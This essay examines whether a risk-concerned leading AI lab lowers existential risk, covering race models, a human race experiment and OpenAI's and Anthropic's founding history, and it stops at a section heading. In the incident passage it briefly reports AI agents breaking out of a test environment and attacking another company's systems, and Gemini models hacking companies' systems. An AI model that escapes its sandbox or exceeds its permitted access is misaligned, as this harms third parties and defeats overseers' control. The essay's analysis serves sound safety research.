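# Does it matter whether the leading AI lab takes existential risk seriously, and what happens if another lab replaces it?

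## The question: what a leading lab's view of AI risk could change

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems are known as labs. In late 2026 the two leading labs are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both warn that their own systems could endanger humanity. Both also want to help write the rules for AI, and ABC News asked what they have to gain in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). They continue to build these systems, usually arguing that someone is going to build very powerful AI and that it is better if the people who do so are afraid of it.

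That defence makes two claims. The first is that the leading company's attitude changes what happens to everybody else. The second is that a financial shock, a law, a government order or a voluntary stop could put a worse company in the lead.

The case for keeping a careful lab in front requires both that a lab's attitude to risk affects how safely it acts and that its likely replacement would be less careful. Either can be true without the other. If the three strongest labs were equally worried and equally careful, attitude might still matter a great deal, since three reckless labs would be far more dangerous, but it would make no difference which of the three led. If a reckless lab were a month behind a careful one, and competition pushed both into the same shortcuts, a change of leader would be likely but harmless.

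Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. This includes a world in which people survive but can never again steer events. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey that used similar wording. The respondents were 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, and more than half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or higher.

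A risk-concerned lab is one whose decision-makers believe AI poses a serious existential risk and say so. A dismissive lab is the opposite. For example, when an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Many labs are harder to place. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, reviewed the essays that heads of American labs have written since 2024 about what could go wrong, and found that China is not producing the same kind of essay. But silence is weak evidence of dismissal, because a lab's leaders may have reasons to keep their worries private.

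Concern about extinction also doesn't make a lab careful in general. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to the harm chatbots do now.

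### What counts as leading

The leading lab, or leader, is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, whether that model is released or internal. Its lead is how far ahead it is of the next lab, the runner-up, usually measured in months. These definitions are difficult to apply.

Released models are the easiest to compare because outsiders can test them. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gives each company's best model the same score, 174. Labs also have stronger unreleased models that outsiders can't rank, and Parekh notes that insiders at both companies fear what those models can do. Unreleased models still belong in the definition, because a model can do damage inside the company that built it before it is released.

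Compute, the chips and data centres that training needs, is another indicator, though a better one of who will lead than of who leads now. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Only about half of that falls due by the end of 2030.

Revenue pays for compute, and the lead in revenue can change quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and, based on press reports, at $65 billion by the end of July 2026, well above OpenAI's $40 billion or so. The current figures are also uncertain. Parekh's scoreboard puts OpenAI at about $70 billion in late November, but seven weeks earlier *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously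 reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. A company can also lead in revenue while its models are only as good as a rival's, and it is the models that could cause a catastrophe.

### From attitude to outcome

A chief executive's view of AI risk can change what happens to the world only if it influences each of several steps in between.

The first question is whether the heads of the labs believe their own warnings about AI risk. Some critics think the warnings are marketing. Alexander replies that these people gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and in some cases before there was an industry to promote. That is good evidence that they meant the warnings at the time, but weaker evidence about what they would give up to act on them today.

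Next, the lab has to turn that belief into company policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), for example, is a published set of rules that ties the training and release of models to safety measures. Other labs have similar documents.

Policy then has to govern what the company does with a particular model, and Anthropic provides examples both for and against this. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, one of the stricter sets of safeguards in its policy. The post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had classed the model as risky and released it without meeting requirements it had earlier promised to meet, though one reader asked whether this technically broke the commitment. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company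 held back a later model, Mythos, for four months on safety grounds.

One careful company among several reckless ones does limited good, so its effect depends largely on whether its practices spread to rivals and into law. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful leading lab prompts the others to adopt safer practices. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company's approach, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

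Its influence on law is more contested. In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that by circulating a bill, a company tells Congress what it is asking for. Lawmakers may also not share the worry about existential risk. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, President Trump said in September that he had no concerns about AI extinction, in a week when lab staff were calling for limits.

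The last step is the outcome itself, for which there is no direct evidence because no existential catastrophe has happened. The available evidence comes from smaller failures. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI admitted its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. How much we can infer from an incident like that about the chance of something irreversible is a matter of judgement.

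Concern can get lost anywhere along this route, and four causes come up again and again.

Competition is the most obvious reason a lab might change its policy without changing its view of the risk. In the third version of its RSP, Anthropic dropped a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Its reason, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that with rivals pressing on, holding blindly to that principle would not make the world safer. Anthropic could have reached that conclusion even if no one there had become less afraid.

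Investors and creditors are another. Anthropic has committed to buying computing worth about eleven times its yearly revenue at the October rate. To pay for it, the company needs its income to keep growing, and a long pause would threaten that growth whatever its founders think.

Staff can hold a company to its stated beliefs, or they can leave, as an Anthropic researcher did on September 8 over the industry's attitude to safety. They can also disagree with each other. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, thinks OpenAI lost its lead partly because of internal conflict in the years after ChatGPT came out.

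A lab can also be sincerely afraid of AI risk and well funded, and still be wrong about what its model will do. Millar's list of incidents includes Google's announcement in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May without knowing it.

### The gap that counts

To compare one leader with another, it helps to write the risk as a sum. Call the period when the outcome gets settled the decisive time: roughly, when some lab has a model capable enough that mishandling it could be irreversible. For each lab $i$, let $p_i$ be the chance that it leads at that time, and $r_i$ the chance of an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then

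$$R = \sum_i p_i \, r_i$$

with the $p_i$ adding up to one. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Lab | Chance it leads | Risk if it leads | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, concerned | 60% | 10% | 6.0 points |
| B, runner-up | 30% | 12% | 3.6 points |
| C, dismissive | 10% | 20% | 2.0 points |

The total is 11.6%. If A drops out and its whole 60% chance of leading goes to B, the total rises to 12.8%. If it goes to C instead, the total rises to 17.6%. In both cases the change equals A's chance of leading times the difference between its replacement's risk and its own. The replacement is whichever lab takes over first place, which may not be the runner-up. For example, a law or a financial crash could hurt both A and B and leave C in the lead.

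The table does not include a perfect lab with a risk of 1%, because nobody expects such a lab to lead. People arguing about Anthropic often confuse two comparisons, one with the available alternatives and one with a perfect lab. Mowshowitz separates them, writing that a company can be better than every available alternative and still fall short of what the situation demands.

How far A falls short of the ideal still matters for A's own decisions. If A halved its own risk, the total would fall by 3 points, more than twice as much as it rises when B replaces A. Cutting corners to stay ahead also stops being worthwhile once it raises A's own risk from 10% to 12%, because the total is then no lower than it would be with B in the lead.

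The sum simplifies by treating $r_i$ as a fixed trait of a lab, when the same lab would surely be safer with a six-month lead than with a two-week one. It also treats the risks as independent of who else is in the race, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### Three views of the leader's character

On one view, the character of the leading lab matters a great deal. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, illustrated this view in June 2026 with the image of a vanguard sent into a dangerous forest. The vanguard will meet the danger first and choose how fast to walk, so it matters whether it expects danger. On this view, the $r_i$ in the sum differ widely.

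In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker explains why a leading lab's view of risk could matter. Making a model safer takes money or time, or means giving up some capability, for instance when a lab pays for closer monitoring during training or delays when something looks wrong. No market forces a company to do this. Decker expects the companies that do it to act out of ideology, and says they can do so only with a lead over at least the trailing companies and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up and take bigger risks. On this view, a lab must have a lead as well as care about safety, and CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be worth less than a month when Anthropic needs to use it.

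Others think competition matters far more than a lab's character. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, writes that the labs are more afraid than they have ever been and that none of them can stop. If that is right, the $r_i$ are close together, and replacing one leader with another would change little. The rewritten RSP fits this view well, but other evidence doesn't fit as well. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in summer 2026 and now doubts that the company does good on balance, still credits it with real sacrifices. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) lists outside evaluators working inside the company, a delay to its next big training run, and a substantial number of researchers moved from capabilities to safety. Anthropic could not have made any of these sacrifices if competition decided everything.

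Some argue that concern about AI risk makes things worse, because it gives a company a reason to race that it would otherwise lack. Zarkesh describes how this happens from the inside. If you believe your company is likelier than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Anthropic also has a motive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because the more charitably it sees them, the harder it is to defend its own acceleration. Thompson, writing from outside, makes a similar argument that a company that believes it alone takes the danger seriously can excuse almost any decision that favours its business.

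Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, goes further. He argues that a careful lab's plan to accelerate now and use its lead for safety later amounts to basically the same thing as an openly domineering plan to win the race. He was answering Alexander, who says in a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most concerned companies. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is not sure whether it is moral to build the technology because you could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that job has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

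The answer depends on what the rivals would have done without the concerned lab. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the whole race by advancing the frontier itself and by putting more pressure on OpenAI and Google. We can add this effect to the table by assuming that the race is calmer without A, so the risk at each remaining lab falls by a quarter, to 9% for B and 15% for C. If B again inherits A's whole chance of leading, the total risk falls this time, from 11.6% to 9.6%.

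## A model of the race, and an experiment on people who fall behind

How much care a lab takes depends on its rivals as well as its beliefs. Game theorists have tried to work out how much a given lead improves safety, and what happens when the trailing lab doesn't share the leader's fears.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of this kind. It was first a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. Each unit of safety therefore lowers a team's score by one unit. This loss represents the burden of safety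 that Decker describes, often called the alignment tax.

Only the winner's safety affects what happens next. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. When $e = 0$, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, and when $e = 1$, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

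Every team in the model knows it would lose everything in a disaster, so they are all concerned about risk. The danger comes entirely from the competition between them.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $D$. The leader chooses safety $s$. To overtake it, the runner-up has to be less safe by more than $D$, so the best it can do is to win with safety just under $s - D$. Its expected payoff from undercutting the leader is then about

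$$s - D.$$

If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability $s$, and the runner-up values that success at $1 - e$. Its expected payoff is

$$s(1 - e).$$

Undercutting pays when

$$s - D > s(1 - e), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{D}{e}.$$

So the most safety the leader can afford is

$$s_{\max} = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{e}\right).$$

The leading lab has no reason to choose less safety than its lead allows, because that would only add risk to a race it is already winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, also capped at 1, with $\Delta$ for the gap. They also explain that at that level of safety, the runner-up doesn't consider winning worth the extra risk.

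The example below uses invented numbers and, unlike the paper, allows a team to be dismissive. The leader is ahead by $D = 0.2$, and enmity is $e = 0.25$. A dismissive team believes its AI will work whatever it does, so it sees safety only as a drawback and chooses a safety level of 0.

| Leader | Runner-up | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Concerned | 0.8 | 20% |
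| Concerned | Dismissive | 0.2 | 80% |
| Dismissive | Either | 0 | 100% |

When both teams are concerned, the leader can give up $0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8$ for safety. A dismissive runner-up gives up nothing and competes with its full capability, so the leader can give up only its lead of 0.2. A dismissive leader also gives up nothing. The percentages are extreme because a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster in this model, but the comparison between the rows is still useful.

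Having a concerned leader instead of a dismissive one lowers the risk by 80 points if the runner-up is concerned, but by only 20 if the runner-up is dismissive. When a concerned lab leads, changing a dismissive runner-up's mind lowers the risk by 60 points. That is a good argument for Anthropic's race to the top, provided a concerned leader can persuade the lab behind it.

The size of the lead can matter as much as anyone's attitude, so a change of leader can be dangerous simply because it leaves the top labs closer together. Suppose the concerned leader drops out and an equally concerned runner-up takes its place, only 0.05 ahead of the next lab, which is also concerned. The new leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk rises from 20% to 80%.

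The $e$ in the formula is the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up decides whether to undercut the leader. If $e$ doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the level of safety the leader can maintain without being undercut halves to 0.4. A lab can be terrified of AI and still have high enmity, for example because it thinks the leader can't be trusted with the technology. So Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its competitors matters for safety as well as fairness.

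The formula also gives only an upper limit on the leader's safety level. A runner-up that expects to lose gives up nothing by choosing a safety level of 0, since only the winner's safety counts. If it does, a concerned leader has to drop to 0.2 to stay ahead, just as if the runner-up were dismissive. In the example, any level from 0.2 to 0.8 is stable for the leader, meaning that neither team could do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues report the top of that range. In a real race, the leader's level would depend on what it expected from the runner-up, so a runner-up that only seemed reckless could do as much harm as a reckless one.

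### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is set at random between 0 and 1. With two teams and enmity $e = 1$, the chance is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows all of them. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Halving enmity in the two-team race lowers the chance to zero without that knowledge and to 42% with it.

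Adding teams makes a close race more likely, as one would expect. More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress can lead teams to take fewer precautions. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, while a team that can see a rival just behind it knows it has little room for safety.

The model is very simple. Each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. The model also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out when it restates the model. A losing team can't cause a catastrophe in the model, although a real lab in third place could.

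### What economists added in 2026

Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. The closest to the original is *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis about the size of the lead. It combines the race with a model of economic growth in which using more AI makes people richer but also more likely to die. A benevolent planner would accept some of that risk. Currie shows that a leader with a large enough advantage can make the same choice as the planner and still win, because the runner-up could catch up only by taking more risk than winning is worth.

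With Currie's main numbers, the lead has to be at least 3.6 units. At half that, the leader uses about three and a half times as much AI as the planner would, the chance of survival falls from 67% to 25%, and people would have been better off without AI. This supports Decker's view that a lab needs a lead to act on its concern, but we can't work out how many months are enough because Currie's unit has no clear real-world meaning. Even the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for growth.

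Other papers look at how the number of labs affects the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of doom. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers can therefore help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public lab that joins the race.

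Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives durations and probabilities for a similar race. Three identical labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

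The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he sets the strength of the competition so that the labs choose that pace. The model's contribution is the contrast between racing and the common rule, which also holds under a more hopeful assumption. If racing carries a 25% risk, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

The labs in Gan's model all have the same attitude, but one of his calculations approximates a change of attitude across the whole industry. Normally each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, because the other two bear the rest. If each lab counted all of it and still competed for the commercial prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. So in this model, concern would greatly reduce the risk if every lab had it.

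If one lab acts alone and almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls by 18 points to 57%. That is still a large reduction, but only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. The rivals' response also depends on how much winning is worth. If the prize were smaller, they would react to a little restraint by speeding up.

In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs and 75% with three, which favours Zarkesh's argument that Anthropic's presence sped everyone up. But the model's labs are identical, so removing one can't put a more reckless lab in front. More safety spending alone doesn't slow the race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs also put more into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. He therefore expects the race to stay as fast under the White House Accord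 on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

### When rivals can watch each other

Real labs watch each other and respond, which can reverse the 2013 result about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by slowing, but not stopping, capabilities work so that safety research can keep up.

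Which of these lasts depends on how dangerous racing is. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, $\beta$ the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and $g$ the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two thresholds:

$$(1-g)(\alpha - \beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha.$$

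Below the lower threshold, the firms can't sustain pacing. Above the upper one, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't. Between the two, pacing and all-out racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

One of their examples has $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. If the leader slows down, the runner-up catches up. If the runner-up then slows down too, both firms do better than they would by racing. If it keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down. That small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising leader racing.

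These firms fear disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. This is a direct argument that attitude matters, probably most near a threshold, where a little extra concern can change which outcomes are stable. Concern helps less when safety research is far behind, because a leader in their model then races on if waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

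Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when a new model comes out, after a delay $L$. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before anyone notices. With $g = 0.5$ and a six-month delay, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from the testing group METR, so that each firm can learn about the other's unreleased models.

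Whether the labs trust each other also matters. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from those remarks. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low enough, two sensible firms race until disaster strikes, even though neither is the dismissive rival the other fears. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

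Competition can also slow a firm down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back its product to learn from what goes wrong with a rival's. But in the paper's model a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one bad period, and nobody can learn from a rival's mistake if it is irreversible.

### The experiment

All of these models assume that the players calculate well. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race instead. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies. Many ran out of time or failed a comprehension test, which left 338 people in the main analysis. Their average age was 28.

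Each participant ran a company racing against one other participant's. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points straight away. If both players chose safe development, they got 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players could see each other's last move, progress, earnings and risk.

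The danger was a setback that wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round faced the full risk, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half of it. Losers faced no risk.

The table gives expected earnings in points, calculated from the paper's formulas, for players who never change their strategy. The last column shows how often people actually chose unsafe development from the second round on.

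| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At 60% and 90%, two safe players do much better than two unsafe ones, and neither would gain by always playing unsafe instead. But against an opponent who is always unsafe, a player earns less by always playing safe than by always playing unsafe, even at 90%. The concerned leader in the 2013 model faces a similar problem when the runner-up is dismissive.

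Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found practically no difference between them. They added the 10% group later. People in that group chose unsafe development about 8 percentage points more often than people in the other two. The effect is small to moderate (a standardised difference of about 0.3) and barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$ after correction for multiple comparisons).

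Before the race, each participant also chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice measured their willingness to take risks, but it didn't predict how often they chose unsafe development.

The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor of unsafe choices. In one regression, players whose opponent had just chosen unsafe development had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it themselves. Players whose first choice was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

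The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice ($p = 0.048$). If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the effect is no longer significant ($p = 0.11$). After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Because unsafe choices put people ahead, position and past behaviour are hard to separate.

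Even the result about opponents depends on the method. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more aggressive than others, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that a player would also move unsafely by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.057$). Fernández Domingos and Han describe their findings on opponents and position as exploratory, because they looked for these effects after the planned tests had found nothing. The experiment gives reasonable but not strong evidence that people act recklessly when their opponents do, and only slight evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

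### How far players can stand for labs

The biggest difference between the game and an AI race is that only the winner of the game risks the setback. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated which strategies would spread if people copied whatever earned the most. At 90% risk, the best strategy was to start safe and then copy the opponent. Against an unsafe opponent, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race, and so loses but avoids the setback. A lab can't protect itself from an existential catastrophe by coming second. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reason a concerned lab gives for wanting to lead, which is that a reckless winner endangers everyone.

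The gambles don't measure concern about AI either. They measure how someone feels about a known risk to a small sum of money, while concerned and dismissive labs disagree about how large the risk is. In his 2016 answer, for example, Zuckerberg denied the danger, which had nothing to do with how willing he is to take risks. So the finding that risk preferences predicted nothing is poor evidence that a lab's attitude doesn't matter.

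The three risk levels are a better stand-in for attitude. Someone who has read that the maximum risk is 10% is a little like the head of a dismissive lab, and someone who has read 90% is more like the head of a concerned one. On that reading, belief made a modest difference, with unsafe choices falling from 64% at the 10% level to 56% at the 90% level. But both players in a pair always had the same figure. Fernández Domingos and Han didn't run the most useful test, which would put a player who believes the risk is 90% against one who believes it is 10%, and make the setback hit both.

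Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay. Participants played for a few pounds, for about twenty minutes. None had investors to satisfy or staff who might resign, and those pressures could push a real company toward safety or away from it. Players also couldn't negotiate, ask a government for rules or start a third company, as people who distrust the leading lab can.

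## OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021: labs founded to lead more safely

Both of today's leading labs exist because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead at the time. OpenAI's founders didn't want Google to build the first general AI. In 2021, a group of OpenAI's leaders who no longer trusted OpenAI to build it started Anthropic. Most race models take the number of labs as given, so they leave out the possibility that distrust of the leader will create new competitors.

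### What the founders feared in 2015

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and support regulation. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI or by OpenAI itself.

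In his email, Altman made the argument that risk-concerned labs still use, though he didn't explain why he thought nobody could stop AI. A month later he sent a fuller plan for a lab of seven to ten people that would try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it in difficult cases. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

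At the 2026 trial, Musk and Altman gave different accounts of what had worried them. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk said this happened in 2015, when he worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). If Musk's account is right, he was afraid of a leader who dismissed the risks. Altman testified two weeks later that the founders didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). That fear is about concentrated power, and it could apply even to a sincere and careful leader.

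DeepMind, Google's AI lab, shows why the difference matters. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Yet its head, Demis Hassabis, was worried about safety. A month earlier, Musk received an email warning that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The published archive omits the writer's name, but a trial exhibit identifies him as Hassabis. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, partly agreed. He told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime.

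The lab that was supposed to be safer received a safety warning from the rival it feared. In the 2013 race model's terms, both labs were concerned about risk, but there was high enmity between them, which limits how cautious a leader can be.

The same distrust soon appeared inside OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed to get the best results in the field every year, increase its number of chips about eightfold as soon as possible, and eventually gain an "overwhelming hardware advantage". That would take far more money than a nonprofit could raise, so the founders discussed creating a for-profit company and then argued over who would control it.

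Musk wanted control at the start. In September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told him they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk broke off the talks and left the board in February 2018. He now runs a competing lab, xAI.

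Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, and in 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. Because the verdict turned on timing, it did not settle who had been sincere. Musk and Altman both had a lot to gain from their testimony, so the private emails of 2015 are better evidence of what they thought at the time.

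This history is also evidence of how easily the leader can change. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In a December 2018 email described by Quartz (2026), Musk gave OpenAI a zero-percent chance of mattering against competitors like DeepMind without a complete overhaul. Four years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and took the lead. Since a co-founder was this wrong about his own lab, it is hard to be confident today about which lab would replace the current leader.

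### The Charter

OpenAI set out its strategy in a Charter first published in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

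One objection is that a lab that has to lead intensifies the race. OpenAI responded by promising to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Brockman had explained the reason for such a promise in an email that January, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

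If OpenAI kept this promise, it would do a lot of good in the 2013 model, because when the runner-up drops out of a two-team race, the leader no longer has to trade safety for speed. But OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned, and its founders thought the leading project was in the wrong hands. DeepMind had a safety-conscious head in 2016, and that didn't reassure Musk.

Another weakness is that a promise to stop is most valuable in a close race, but labs in such a race can argue that it doesn't yet apply. Suppose two labs are a month apart and each has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Both have reached the typical trigger, but neither is clearly going to build it first.

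When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it described the promise as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if its investors got nothing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026, but Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. That would be a shared delay, and OpenAI could keep competing afterwards.

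OpenAI's emails also contain early evidence that a lab can help the rival it is trying to beat. In July 2017 Sutskever reported, apparently as good news, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to get its own results. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and former OpenAI employee, warned Musk that OpenAI "might in fact be making things worse" if it couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale.

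### Why Anthropic's founders left

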